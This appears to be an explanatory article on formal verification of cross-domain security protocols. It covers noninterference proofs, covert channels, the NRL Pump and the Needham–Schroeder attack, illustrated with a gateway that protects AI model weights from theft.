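# Formal verification of cross-domain security protocols, and how much assurance verified components deliver in practice

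## What are cross-domain protocols, and what does it mean to verify them?

A cross-domain protocol is a set of rules for what may pass between computer systems that must otherwise stay isolated. Armed forces use such protocols to move messages between secret and less secret networks, and operators of industrial plants use them to get readings out of control systems while keeping intruders away from the controls. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a protocol, or the software that enforces it, meets a precise statement of what it must do. Engineers verify these protocols because mistakes at the boundaries between systems can do serious harm, and because testing samples only a few of the inputs an attacker could choose. How much safety a proof provides in a deployed system depends on what the proof covers.

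### Why isolated systems still exchange data

A security domain is a set of machines, data and people under one security policy. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2019) gives as examples a network for SECRET material, a test network with looser rules than the production network beside it, and the internet, which has no defined policy. Where two domains meet, the more trusted one is called the high side and the other the low side. If nothing physically connects them, an air gap protects the high side.

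Complete isolation rarely lasts, because software on the isolated side needs patches, people inside need documents from outside, and people outside need the results of their work. The US National Security Agency's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* lists international, governmental, agency and classification boundaries that information has to cross. Where no approved route exists, people tend to carry files across on removable media. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that this already bridges the air gap, usually without content filtering or a detailed audit trail, and that attackers have broken into air-gapped networks this way.

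The alternative is a cross-domain solution, the hardware and software that control all transfer between two security domains. The glossary entry *cross domain solution* from NIST, the US standards institute, covers both moving data between domains and viewing one domain from another, and allows for one device or several. Under Australian guidance, such a system should block everything by default and pass only data that fits rules fixed in advance. It should also perform a "protocol break", which means ending the incoming network connection, taking out the content and starting a new connection on the far side.

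The guard is the component that inspects each message and passes, changes or blocks it. NIST defines it as a gateway between two systems with different security policies. For a fixed-format message, the guard may only need to read a classification field and check that the destination is allowed to hold data with that classification. Office documents are much harder to check because content can be hidden in many places. Some guards take them apart and rebuild them from the permitted pieces.

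A data diode is a link that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. Two-way solutions commonly use a pair of diodes, one for each direction, each with its own filters.

A separation kernel does a similar job inside a single computer. This small operating-system core divides the machine into partitions that communicate only over permitted channels. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) describes a phone that runs two copies of Android in separate partitions and the encryption software outside both. Malware that takes over Android still cannot bypass the encryption to send data.

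An attested channel is a protected connection that one machine opens only after the other has supplied attestation, which is signed evidence of the hardware and software it is running. The evidence often comes from a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that shields a program's memory from the rest of the machine and from its operator. Attestation is meant to expose an attacker who impersonates this environment. Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues count such an attacker among the grave threats to secrecy in *vCDS*, their design for a cross-domain solution that can run in the cloud.

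Official guidance has recently moved away from relying on a single device at the boundary. In 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued guidance that treats cross-domain work as a pipeline of functions, each adding confidence in the data as it moves between zones of trust. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the guidance is meant for organisations that expect a targeted attack with serious consequences, and it covers uses such as calls to services hosted in another environment.

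### An example: the weights behind the gateway

An AI developer that sells access to a large model might divide its systems into a weights domain and a service domain. The weights domain holds the accelerators (the specialised chips that run the model) and the stored weights (the model's learned numbers). Anyone who copies the weights has, for most purposes, copied the model. The service domain takes requests from customers, checks their accounts and returns answers. A gateway passes requests into the weights domain and answers back to the service domain. The outside network lies beyond the service domain, and the developer does not control it.

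Four things must hold:

1. There is no unauthorised release. Answers leave the weights domain, and weights do not.
2. There is no tampering. Nobody on the service side can alter the weights, the software that runs them or a message in transit.
3. The endpoints are authentic. Each machine is talking to the machine it believes it is talking to, running the software it is supposed to run.
4. There is no path around the gateway, whether a forgotten maintenance port, a second network card or a backup system with its own connection.

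The first three requirements correspond to the Australian guidance's objectives of confidentiality, integrity and authenticity, and the fourth to its "No bypass" principle. Daughety and colleagues focused on confidentiality alone, arguing that each further objective adds technology and therefore risk. That choice is sensible for some systems but would be a poor one in the example, where a failure of integrity would soon lead to a failure of confidentiality. The Australian guidance describes an attacker who sends malicious software up to the high side and then uses it to push secrets back down the return path.

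The return path is also the awkward part of the design. A single diode pointing inwards would keep the weights safe, but it would also block the answers that users need. Those answers are free text, which offers practically unlimited ways to hide other data. The Australian Signals Directorate concedes that a cross-domain solution handling complex data is unlikely to remove the risk of smuggling altogether and can only reduce the bandwidth available for it. As an invented example, suppose the weights fill one terabyte and answers leave at one megabyte per second in total. An attacker who controlled every outgoing byte would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to steal the weights. If the attacker could hide stolen data in only one byte out of every hundred, it would take more than three years. The gateway can therefore enforce a limit on how many bytes leave per hour,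 but it cannot guarantee that no weights leave.

### What a proof connects

Getting from the first of those statements to the second means moving from one kind of object to another. A verified gateway involves five such objects, and most confusion about the word "verified" comes from failing to distinguish them.

The real-world requirement is the outcome the developer wants, namely that thieves do not get the weights. The specification is a precise statement that stands in for that requirement, for instance that every message leaving the gateway answers an earlier request, has a permitted format and keeps the hourly total below a limit. The model is a mathematical description of the design, including its queues, counters and possible steps. The source code is what programmers write. The running binary consists of the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source code and a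 processor executes.

*Formal methods*, by the US software company Galois, describes a hypothetical nuclear reactor that must shut down if its temperature leaves a safe range. One function takes a whole number and returns "true" if it is below 2,200. A tester would try a few values on either side of the limit. The formal approach attaches a contract to the function, which states that the result is true for every input below 2,200 and false for every input of 2,200 or more. A tool then translates the contract and code into mathematics and tries to prove both claims for all inputs at once. A tester could run all 4.3 billion cases for one 32-bit number, but two such numbers have about 18 quintillion combinations, so only a proof is practical.

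The example's contract also sets an upper limit on temperature but no lower one, apparently by accident. A reading of minus 1,000 degrees is below absolute zero on any ordinary scale and can only mean a broken sensor, yet both the function and the contract accept it as valid. The proof would still succeed, because it checks that the code meets the contract, not that the contract captures the requirement.

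| Link | What can connect the two | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement to specification | Review, testing, experience | Whether this is the right property |
| Specification to model | Proof that every behaviour of the model satisfies the specification | Whether the model leaves out something that matters |
| Model to source code | Refinement proof | Whether the proof gives the programming language its true meaning |
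| Source code to binary | A verified compiler, or a proof about one compiler's output | Whether the description of the processor is accurate |

Refinement, in the third row, means that every behaviour of the more detailed description is one that the more abstract description allows. Write B(x) for the set of behaviours of x. If proofs establish that

B(binary) ⊆ B(source) ⊆ B(model),

and if every behaviour in B(model) satisfies the specification, then so does every behaviour of the binary. This is why engineers put up with the labour of refinement: they can reason about the simple description and carry the result down to the complicated one. It works directly for rules that each single behaviour either keeps or breaks, such as the hourly limit. Secrecy properties like noninterference, under which actions in one domain make no difference to what another can observe, compare behaviours with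 each other and need extra care.

Few projects prove the whole chain from high-level security properties down to machine code. Potts and colleagues report such a proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. By comparison, they note, the top level of the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, at the time required formal proof only as far as a low-level design. Their paper comes from a defence contractor and a research institute that were promoting this technology, so its enthusiasm needs some discounting. But they justifiably complain that people have used "verified" both for a check of one property on a very abstract model with an unreliable tool and for full correctness of a binary. They recommend that anyone who claims a system is verified state exactly what the proof covers and what it assumes.

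Even the full chain of proofs ends with how instructions behave in a mathematical model of the processor. Hardware engineers have to determine whether the physical chip matches that model.

### Three ways of getting a proof

Model checking is the most automatic approach to formal verification. The engineer describes the system as a set of states and permitted steps, and a program explores every state the system can reach. If it finds a violation, it returns the sequence of steps that led there, which is often more useful to a designer than a successful check. The number of states can be too large to explore one by one. A queue of ten one-byte messages alone has 256^10 possible contents, about 10^24. Tools use encodings that handle many states together. Engineers also shrink the model or limit the number of steps, which narrows what the result covers.

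Automated protocol analysis is a related method specialised for cryptographic exchanges. Tools such as ProVerif and Tamarin commonly work in a symbolic model, which treats the cryptography as perfect and gives the attacker control of the whole network. The attacker can read, block and replay messages, and forge new ones from pieces it has seen. An analyst might check whether any combination of these actions, across any number of simultaneous sessions, can make the gateway accept an old request as new. The tool may find an attack, prove that none exists in the model, or run without ever finishing.

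In interactive proof, a person supplies the argument and a proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq or Lean, checks every step. The method can handle unbounded data and intricate code that automatic search can't, but few people have the skill to use it. Galois, which sells formal methods, puts theorem provers at the difficult end of its range and calls using them across an entire system untenable. Contract checking, as in the reactor example, is closer to the easy end.

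The developer in the example could reasonably use protocol analysis for the attested channel, a model checker for the gateway's queues and counters, and interactive proof for the kernel that keeps the gateway's parts separate. Each method would produce a result about a different model, and someone would still have to show that the results fit together.

### Assumptions and the trusted computing base

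The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the security claim to hold, and designers try to make it small. Potts and colleagues describe how the security of a million-line system can depend on a few tens of thousands of lines. Designers first prove that the system starts with the intended components and permissions. They then prove that the kernel and the few trusted components behave properly even when attackers control other parts. They assume the remaining software is malicious, rather than proving anything about its behaviour, and show that its initial permissions, which the kernel enforces, give it no way to violate the security property.

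Small is not empty, however, and whatever remains enters the theorem as a condition. Every such theorem has the form

A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ together imply P,

where P is the security property and the As are assumptions. For the gateway they might include that the processor follows its manual, that the machine started with the verified binary, that the configuration permits only the listed channels and that the signing keys are secret. If a technician fits a second network card to a machine in the weights domain, the theorem remains true. It has merely stopped applying, and the weights can leave by the new route.

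Potts and colleagues name three assumptions that lie behind any verification but do not appear in the formula: that the model represents the system faithfully, that the formal property expresses what people wanted, and that the proof tool is sound. The last is probably the least worrying for a well-built proof assistant. Isabelle, for example, confines the code that could admit a false theorem to a relatively small core, and can export proofs for a separate, simple program to check. Further proofs can help with the other two. Proving that a specification implies an expected consequence raises confidence in it, and a failed attempt may reveal a missing lower limit, but such checks catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to look for.

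Daughety and colleagues call a system trusted if people believe it can withstand a security event, and trustworthy if there is proof that it can. The distinction is useful, but their claim that proven trustworthiness "cannot be broken" goes too far, because an attacker can succeed by making one of the proof's assumptions false. Potts and colleagues take a better position by recommending tests of whether the assumptions hold, but they treat these as the only tests still necessary, which presumes that the list of assumptions is complete.

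### High assurance

The Australian Signals Directorate considers a cross-domain solution "high assurance" when there is a high level of confidence that its security functions work as intended, in an environment that includes national security threats as well as ordinary crime. A proof is one of the strongest justifications for that confidence, but only for the part of the system it covers. Confidence in the rest has to come from other measures, such as physical inspection for stray network cards, control of the supply chain for the chips, and separation of duties so that no single administrator can change the whole path. The usual way to combine these justifications is an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence and assumptions attached to each claim.

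The directorate does not expect to put entire cross-domain solutions through its High Assurance evaluation programme, and it notes that a high level of assurance gets harder to establish as components grow more complex. It encourages the use of highly assured parts, such as data diodes, inside the larger system. A developer who installs a verified diode or kernel still has to justify trust in the rest of the system.

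## How is the absence of forbidden information flow stated and proved?

The first requirement on the example gateway was that it let answers out of the weights domain but keep the weights in. Proving this requires a mathematical definition of what it means for information not to flow. Early definitions listed which programs may read and write which files. Most proofs of secrecy now use later definitions, which compare what an observer sees in different runs of the same system.

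### Rules about reading and writing

The best-known early rules are those of David Bell and Leonard LaPadula. Bell (2005), in *Looking Back at the Bell-La Padula Model*, dates their burst of modelling to the years 1972 to 1975. They started from the military practice of classifying documents. Every program has a clearance, every file has a classification, and the levels are ordered, for instance from unclassified up to top secret. Two rules govern access:

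- read only if classification(file) ≤ clearance(program)
- write only if clearance(program) ≤ classification(file)

People usually shorten these rules to "no read up" and "no write down". The second rule has no obvious counterpart for paper documents, since an officer with a secret clearance may write an unclassified letter. It exists to stop Trojan horses, which are programs that do something useful while secretly working for an attacker. Without it, a Trojan horse running with a secret clearance could copy a secret file into an unclassified one.

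The rules cover only the objects that the designers listed, but a computer has much other state. Suppose a secret program and an unclassified program share a disk. The secret program either fills the disk or leaves room on it, and the unclassified program learns which by trying to save a file. Neither program has broken the rules, yet one bit has passed from the secret program to the unclassified one. This is a covert channel, a way to pass information through a mechanism not meant for communication.

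The Bell–LaPadula model had a leak of this kind. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, explains that two of the model's sample operations for changing access rights on Multics, an early time-sharing system, permit insecure flows. The model did not include the table of access rights among its objects, so its rules did not restrict what a program could signal by changing the table. Rushby also points out that the model never defined "observe" and "alter". Someone could swap the two meanings, satisfy every rule, and build a system that lets programs alter only files below their own level.

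### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) proposed that one domain does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can change what the second sees. This definition does not mention files or access rights. Rushby restates it for a simple machine with a starting state s₀ and a set of actions. Each action a belongs to one domain, written dom(a). Performing action a in state s gives a new state, step(s, a), and returns a result, output(s, a). Performing a sequence of actions α from state s leads to the state run(s, α).

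A policy is a relation between domains. Write u ⇝ v if the policy allows u to affect v; every domain may affect itself. The definition then needs one operation, called purge, which goes through a sequence and deletes every action by a domain that must not affect v:

purge(empty, v) = empty

purge(a followed by α, v) = a followed by purge(α, v), if dom(a) ⇝ v

purge(a followed by α, v) = purge(α, v), otherwise

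The machine is secure if, for every sequence α and every action a,

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a).

A domain performs the action a after the history α and observes the result. The machine is secure if, for every a and α, the result is the same as it would have been if the domains forbidden to send information to that domain had done nothing. This definition covers leaks through the full disk, the access table and any other mechanism in the model, including those nobody thought to list.

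Unlike a breach of the hourly limit, a violation of this requirement does not show up in the log of a single run, because detecting it requires comparison with another run, which may never have taken place. Specialists call such a requirement a hyperproperty, a property of sets of runs, and *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) cites noninterference as a typical example. Testers would need to try pairs of histories, which can be of any length.

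### Checking one step at a time

Engineers avoid the infinite number of histories through a technique called unwinding, which Goguen and Meseguer also introduced. For each domain u, the engineer first chooses which states look alike to u, written s ~u t. There are then three things to prove, for all states s and t:

- Output consistency: if s and t look alike to the domain that performs a, then output(s, a) = output(t, a).
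- Step consistency: if s ~u t, then step(s, a) ~u step(t, a).
- Local respect: if the policy does not allow dom(a) ⇝ u, then s ~u step(s, a).

The proof is by induction on the length of the history. It compares two copies of the machine that start in the same state, one performing the full history and the other the purged one. When the next action may affect u, both copies perform it, and step consistency ensures that they still look alike to u. When the action must not affect u, only the first copy performs it, and local respect ensures that u cannot see the difference. The copies therefore look alike to u after any history, and output consistency then guarantees identical results.

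A gateway with forty kinds of action and three domains therefore needs at most 280 lemmas (120 for step consistency, 120 for local respect and 40 for output consistency) instead of an unlimited number of comparisons. Each lemma must hold in every state, and much of the work is ruling out states that the machine can never reach. Rushby proves that suitable "looks alike" relations exist for every machine that meets the purge definition, so a machine for which none exist leaks information.

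Rushby also uses unwinding to show that the old access rules imply noninterference if the access table never changes and the mechanism enforcing it meets three conditions. An action's result may depend only on data its domain may read, any new value the action writes may depend only on such data, and the action may change only data its domain may write. The Bell–LaPadula rules are therefore sound for such systems, but few practical systems keep their access tables fixed.

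The purge definition does not protect the weights if an operator loaded them before the first action, because they are then part of s₀ and purging deletes only actions. Von Oheimb's *Information Flow Control Revisited* adds a complementary property called nonleakage, which does not centre on whether actions are observable. The induction above already proves more than the purge definition requires, because it works from any two states that look alike to u, including two that differ only in the stored weights. A team that proves the three conditions, with a view for the service domain that leaves out the weights, has therefore covered stored secrets as well.

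### Letting information through the guard

Plain noninterference is too strict for any system with a guard. Suppose the gateway's policy forbids the weights domain to affect the service domain. Purging then deletes everything the weights domain did, and the customer must see the same thing whether or not the model ran, so a gateway that returns answers fails the test. If the policy instead allows the weights domain to affect the service domain, the definition permits every flow between them, including a copy of the weights.

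The developer wants something in between, a policy with

service ⇝ weights, weights ⇝ guard, guard ⇝ service,

but without weights ⇝ service. Such a policy is intransitive: information may go from the first domain to the second and from the second to the third, but not directly from the first to the third. Rushby's own example is an encryption device. Message bodies pass from its plaintext side to its network side through the cipher, and headers pass through a bypass because switches on the network have to read them. There must be no other route.

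Goguen and Meseguer tried to cover such policies in 1982, and their method was wrong. Haigh and Young found a satisfactory definition a few years later, but Rushby argued that the unwinding theorem they attached to it was either false or of very little use. Given this history he had his own theorem checked by machine, with a proof tool called EHDM. The definition changes only the purge. An action by the weights domain now stays in the history if a chain of permitted steps leads from it to the observer, and disappears otherwise. More exactly, let sources(α, u) be the set of domains that can still reach u during α:

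sources(empty, u) = {u}

sources(a followed by α, u) = sources(α, u) together with dom(a), if dom(a) ⇝ v for some v in sources(α, u)

sources(a followed by α, u) = sources(α, u), otherwise

The new purge keeps an action a that is followed by the sequence α exactly when dom(a) belongs to sources(a followed by α, u). Suppose the weights domain computes an answer, the guard releases it, and the weights domain then computes a second answer. The first computation is allowed to affect what the customer sees, but the second is not.

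Step consistency must also change. When the guard releases an answer, two states that looked alike to the service domain may stop looking alike, because different answers were waiting in the guard. Rushby's weaker condition requires the states to look alike after an action only if they looked alike beforehand to both the observer and the acting domain. The guard's action can therefore reveal only information that was already visible to the guard. Output consistency and local respect do not change.

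This kind of proof shows that nothing gets from the weights domain to the service domain except through the guard, but it does not show that the guard releases the right things. A guard that copied the weights into its answers would still satisfy the theorem. Rushby notes in a footnote that specifying what the components on the permitted path must do is a separate problem.

Some projects have solved the separate problem of limiting what deliberate releases reveal, for systems with clear disclosure rules. Barthe describes a conference management system and a social platform whose designers proved confidentiality in Isabelle using bounded deducibility, a framework that allows deliberate release. That approach needs a precise statement of what an observer may learn. For a conference, the statement might specify who may read a review and from what date. Nobody has a comparable statement for free-text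 answers from a language model, since every useful answer depends on the weights. For the gateway, intransitive noninterference can therefore confine the problem to the guard, and the limit on outgoing bytes has to provide much of the remaining protection.

### A full buffer as a signal

Requests travel in the permitted direction, from the service domain into the weights domain, but handling them can still leak information the other way. Suppose requests wait in a buffer that holds one. When the service side submits a request, a reply appears in its mailbox, "accepted" if the buffer was empty and "full" if it was not. The weights side takes requests out when it is ready for them, so the reply can reveal whether it has taken the previous one.

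In one history, the service side submits a request, the weights side takes it, and the service side submits another and reads "accepted". Purging the weights side's action, which did not pass through the guard, leaves a second history in which the service side submits twice in a row and reads "full". The results differ, so the gateway is insecure under both the intransitive and the plain definitions.

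Unwinding exposes the fault without comparing histories, because no choice of what the service side sees satisfies all three conditions. If the service side sees only its mailbox, it cannot distinguish two states in which the mailbox reads "accepted" but the buffer is empty in one and full in the other. After one more submission, the mailbox reads "accepted" in the first and "full" in the second, which violates step consistency. If the buffer also counts as visible to the service side, the two states no longer look alike and step consistency holds. But the weights side then changes something visible to the service side whenever it takes a request, which violates local respect.

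To use the leak, an attacker needs a hostile program in the weights domain and a partner on the service side. The program empties the buffer to send a one and leaves it full to send a zero. At one bit per acknowledgement and 1,000 acknowledgements a second, the channel carries 1,000 bits a second. At that rate, sending a 256-bit cryptographic key takes about 0.26 seconds, and sending one terabyte of weights (8 × 10¹² bits) takes about 254 years.

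The same channel can expose the key but poses a negligible threat to the weights. Moskowitz and Kang argue in *Covert Channels* that a covert channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, is not enough to judge the danger. This example supports them, because the danger also depends on how long the secret is and how long the attacker can wait. But a thousand such buffers working in parallel would cut the time needed to leak the weights from 254 years to about three months. A thief would also need only the key if an encrypted copy of the weights were stored in a backup outside the weights domain.

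### The NRL Pump

The simplest fix is to remove the acknowledgement, as a data diode does. The sender then gets no confirmation that a message arrived, and it may overwrite or discard unread requests. The US Naval Research Laboratory designed the Pump for people who need reliable delivery but must also keep the leak small. In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, Kang and Moskowitz (1993) began by working out how large the leak is in an ordinary design, where a full buffer makes the sender wait.

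In such a buffer the acknowledgement always has the same content, and the high side signals through its timing. Suppose it can cause a delay of either θ or 2θ. The number N(k) of different signals it can send in time k then satisfies

N(k) = N(k − θ) + N(k − 2θ),

since every signal ends with either a short delay or a long one. This is the rule behind the Fibonacci numbers, and N(k) grows in proportion to φ^(k/θ), where φ = (1 + √5)/2 is the golden ratio. The capacity is therefore (log₂ φ)/θ, or about 0.69/θ. If the high side may also use delays of 3θ, 4θ and so on without limit, the capacity rises to 1/θ. The delay θ cannot be shorter than the fixed overhead of one exchange, so the worst case is one bit per overhead time. With an overhead of one millisecond that comes to 1,000 bits a second, the same rate as in the gateway example.

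The Pump is a trusted device between the two sides. It stores each incoming message in an n-message buffer and sends the acknowledgement itself after a random delay, whose average is set to match a moving average of the high side's last m response times. This slows an honest sender very little, because it could not have kept sending faster than the high side reads. It also makes it much harder for a dishonest high side to signal through its response times. Because the buffer seldom fills, the low side can rarely detect a single slow response and instead sees a noisy average.

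Kang and Moskowitz drew the delays from an exponential distribution, partly because it has no upper limit. If the random delay had a maximum, the high side could delay its response past the maximum and send a noise-free signal.

They then considered how an attacker might respond. The high side could answer quickly m times to bring the average down, hold back for another m intervals so that the buffer fills, and finally send one symbol. That costs 2m + 1 intervals per symbol. Or it could signal through the moving average itself, but each response shifts the average by only a fraction 1/m of the change. With m at least as large as n, they arrived at a worst-case bound of

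1 / (n × overhead),

which is n times smaller than without the Pump.

| Route out of the weights domain | Bits per second | 256-bit key | One terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control of answers, at one megabyte per second | 8,000,000 | 32 microseconds | 11.6 days |
| Acknowledgements, 1,000 per second | 1,000 | 0.26 seconds | 254 years |
| Acknowledgements through a Pump with n = 100 | 10 | 26 seconds | about 25,000 years |

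A Pump of this size still leaks the key in under half a minute. The buffer would have to hold about 340,000 messages for the bound to stretch the theft to a whole day. Keys therefore need a different defence, such as keeping them out of reach of any program that can influence the buffer.

The bound deserves some caution because it is neither a measurement nor a machine-checked theorem. For signals through the moving average, Kang and Moskowitz wrote that a full analysis would be complicated and that they "feel" the bound still holds. The laboratory later built the device, as Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck recount in *The Pump*, and extended the design to networks. In *Directed information and the NRL network pump*, Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues (2010) modelled the pump in certain situations as a communication system with feedback.

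### When a correct refinement leaks

Carrying a proof down to the code by refinement can fail to preserve secrecy. Suppose the specification allows the gateway to return each answer after any whole number of milliseconds from one to ten. A careless or hostile programmer could make the delay depend on the next decimal digit of the weights. The refinement proof would still succeed because the specification permits every delay, but each answer would leak a digit.

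Morgan (2006), in *The Shadow Knows*, illustrates the refinement paradox with a one-line program. Let v be a variable that the observer can see, h a hidden variable, and T the set of possible values. The observer learns nothing about h from the instruction "choose v from T", but traditional refinement allows a programmer to replace it with "set v to h", which reveals h completely. The specification kept h secret only because it left the choice of v open, and refinement settles such choices.

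Morgan's remedy is a stricter kind of refinement that tracks a third quantity, the shadow, which is the set of values that h might still have given what the observer has seen. An implementation may not shrink the shadow further than its specification does. "Choose v from T" does not change the shadow, while "set v to h" reduces it to a single value, so replacing the first with the second is no longer allowed. Morgan assumes that the observer remembers earlier values, so a program that sets v to h and then to zero has still revealed h. Refinements that involve only visible variables remain valid, so engineers don't have to search a whole program for secrets before each small change.

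The alternative is to prove a form of noninterference that ordinary refinement cannot break. One way is to require the specification to be deterministic in everything the observer sees. Rushby's machine meets this requirement because each action in each state leads to exactly one next state and one result. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues also chose a form that refinement preserves, which let them carry their information-flow theorem from the kernel's specification to its C code. Compilation raises the same difficulty. Barthe observes that the usual notion of compiler correctness does not preserve security properties, and that there are documented cases of compilers losing them.

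### Why the clock is usually missing

Rushby's machine has states, actions and results, but no clock, so two runs that return the same results count as identical even if one takes a second longer. A proof in this model can therefore miss a timing leak. For example, the designer of the one-request buffer might respond to the failed proof by removing the "full" reply and making the sender wait until there is room. As long as the weights side always makes room eventually, the service side always reads "accepted", and the proof can succeed. The attacker can still send bits through the waiting time, which is the channel that Kang and Moskowitz analysed.

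A model can include some aspects of time. Barthe describes the constant-time policy for cryptographic code, in which the model treats every branch taken and every memory address used as visible to the attacker. The proof shows that neither depends on a secret. This catches many timing leaks without measuring time, but it assumes that the list of visible events is complete for the processor in question.

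Such a list is much harder to draw up for whole systems. The theorem of Murray and colleagues covers stored data and the order of events but not fine-grained timing. They describe one leak that remains, in which a program makes a system call just before its time slice ends, overruns the slice and so delays the start of the next program. They argue that nobody can fully eliminate timing channels on ordinary modern hardware, and that designers can at best reduce the channels' bandwidth to suit the risks of a particular deployment.

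## How are authentication and key exchange between domains verified, and what have the proofs missed?

A proof of noninterference assumes that each action comes from the domain it is labelled with. A kernel can guarantee this within one machine, but a network gateway has only the messages it receives, and anyone with access to the cable can send one. The machines at either end therefore start by running a short protocol to check each other's identity (authentication) and establish a fresh secret key that protects later messages (key exchange). Such protocols often have only three or four messages, yet several have failed years after experts accepted them. Automated analysis now catches many of these failures before deployment. Those it has missed mostly involved something the analysts had not modelled.

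### An attacker who controls the network

The attacker of the symbolic model, who controls the whole network but cannot break the cryptography, goes back to work that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published in the early 1980s. Ye, Metere and Yadav (2024), in *User-Guided Verification of Security Protocols via Sound Animation*, list the few rules that define what such an attacker can work out from the messages collected so far. Write {m}k for message m encrypted with key k, and k⁻¹ for the key that decrypts it:

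- from m and n, build the pair (m, n), and from a pair take either half
- from m and k, build {m}k
- from {m}k and k⁻¹, obtain m

The attacker may apply the rules any number of times. *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* (Cortier and Kremer, 2017) gives an algorithm that decides whether the attacker can derive a given message from a finite set of messages.

Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, defends the assumption of perfect encryption because no protocol could be secure with broken encryption, and because the analysis is looking for attacks that bypass the encryption. This division of labour is sensible if somebody else checks the encryption and if the rules describe it correctly.

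A run is one complete history of the system, including any number of sessions, possibly overlapping, and everything the attacker does. Secrecy means that the attacker cannot derive the secret in any run. Authentication means that in every run, if B completes a session apparently with A, then A had started a session with B. The stronger "injective" version requires a separate start for each completion, so an attacker cannot make B accept twice by replaying one old session. A single run that violates any of these properties refutes it, so a tool can report an attack as a list of messages.

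### Needham–Schroeder, message by message

The standard example is a protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978. Two parties use public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message to A with A's public key pk(A), but only A can decrypt it. The full protocol has seven messages, four of which fetch public keys from a trusted server. Analysts usually assume that the parties already have the keys and study the other three:

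1. A → B: {Na, A}pk(B)
2. B → A: {Na, Nb}pk(A)
3. A → B: {Nb}pk(B)

Na and Nb are nonces, random numbers that A and B each generate for this session only. In message 1, A sends Na and its name, encrypted so that only B can read them. In message 2, B returns Na to prove that it could decrypt message 1, and adds Nb. In message 3, A returns Nb, which seems to prove to B that A is present, since only A could have decrypted message 2. Both nonces are supposed to remain secret, so A and B could derive a session key from them.

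In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe showed that B can complete a session with A even though A never tried to contact B. The attacker, I, is an ordinary network user with its own key pair. For example, A could be an administrator's workstation, B the gateway to the weights domain, and I a supplier's server that the workstation has a legitimate reason to contact.

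| Step | Session between A and I | Session between B and a false A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sends I {Na, A}pk(I) | |
| 2 | | I sends B {Na, A}pk(B) |
| 3 | | B replies with {Na, Nb}pk(A) |
| 4 | I forwards {Na, Nb}pk(A) to A | |
| 5 | A sends I {Nb}pk(I) | |
| 6 | | I sends B {Nb}pk(B) |

The attacker, I, cannot read B's reply in step 3 because B encrypted it for A. But A expects such a reply from I, so A decrypts it and sends Nb back encrypted for I. The gateway now accepts the supplier's server as the administrator, even though no cipher has failed and A has followed the protocol correctly.

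Lowe's repair adds the responder's name to the encrypted contents of message 2, which becomes {Na, Nb, B}pk(A). In step 4, the workstation would then find B's name where it expects I's, and stop.

Lowe had found the attack by modelling the protocol for FDR, a general-purpose model checker. To authenticate A to B, his specification allowed B to commit to a session with A only after A had started one with B. FDR returned the attack as a run that violated this specification. For the repaired protocol, FDR found no attack on a system with one initiator and one responder, each able to take part in a single session. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on this small one. Each test typically took less than two minutes, so changes could be checked quickly.

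### Why the flaw survived an earlier proof

Lowe broke the protocol 17 years after it was published, by which time it had a proof. Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham himself had analysed it in *A Logic of Authentication* (1989), using what is now called BAN logic. An analyst using this logic translates each message into a statement and derives what the participants are entitled to believe after receiving it. The analyst assumes that the participants are trustworthy.

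Lowe calls the proof incorrect. One could also say that it proved a narrower claim, because his attack needs a dishonest participant with whom A willingly starts a session, and BAN logic did not model such a participant. The difference matters little to somebody who deployed the protocol on a network with dishonest users. Thinking of attackers as outsiders may have been reasonable in the late 1970s, but designers of any protocol between domains have to assume that some account holders are hostile.

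Lal, Jain and Chaplot (2011), in *Approaches to Formal Verification of Security Protocols*, model the attacker explicitly and use strand spaces, a method that traces which earlier message could have caused each later one. From a session that B has completed with A, they can prove that A took part in a session with the same two nonces and some partner X. They can't prove that X is B, because nothing in {Na, Nb}pk(A) identifies the responder. This failed step corresponds to Lowe's attack and suggests adding the responder's identity to the message.

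### Searching for an attack or a proof

Lowe's hand proof for systems of any size applied to one protocol. No program can correctly determine, for every protocol, whether it is secure. This can be shown by building a protocol around an arbitrary computer program M. The honest participants share a key k, and one of them sends the starting state of M encrypted with k. Whenever a participant receives an encrypted state, it computes the next state, which requires only taking pairs apart and rebuilding them, and sends the result encrypted with k. If the state it received is final, it publishes a secret instead.

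The attacker can relay these messages but cannot create new ones, so it learns the secret if and only if M eventually stops. A method that could decide secrecy for every protocol could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The difficulty comes from allowing an unlimited number of sessions. If the analyst fixes the number in advance, secrecy is decidable under the standard rules, but the analysis can miss attacks that need more sessions.

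ProVerif and Tamarin, the two tools most analysts use, both handle unlimited sessions but sometimes fail to give an answer.

ProVerif translates the protocol into logical rules about what the attacker can obtain. For the original Needham–Schroeder protocol, the important rules are these, where X is whichever party A chose to contact and Na[X] is the nonce A generated for it:

- The attacker obtains {Na[X], A}pk(X).
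- From {x, A}pk(B), the attacker obtains {x, Nb}pk(A).
- From {Na[X], y}pk(A), the attacker obtains {y}pk(X).

The first and third rules describe A's behaviour, and the second describes B's. Together with the decryption and encryption rules, they yield Lowe's attack mechanically. Setting X to I in the first rule gives a message that the attacker can open to get Na[I]. Re-encrypting it for B and applying the second rule gives {Na[I], Nb}pk(A). The third rule turns that into {Nb}pk(I), which the attacker can open. In the repaired protocol, the third rule applies only to a message that contains X's name. B's replies contain B's name, so the rule yields {Nb}pk(B), which the attacker cannot open.

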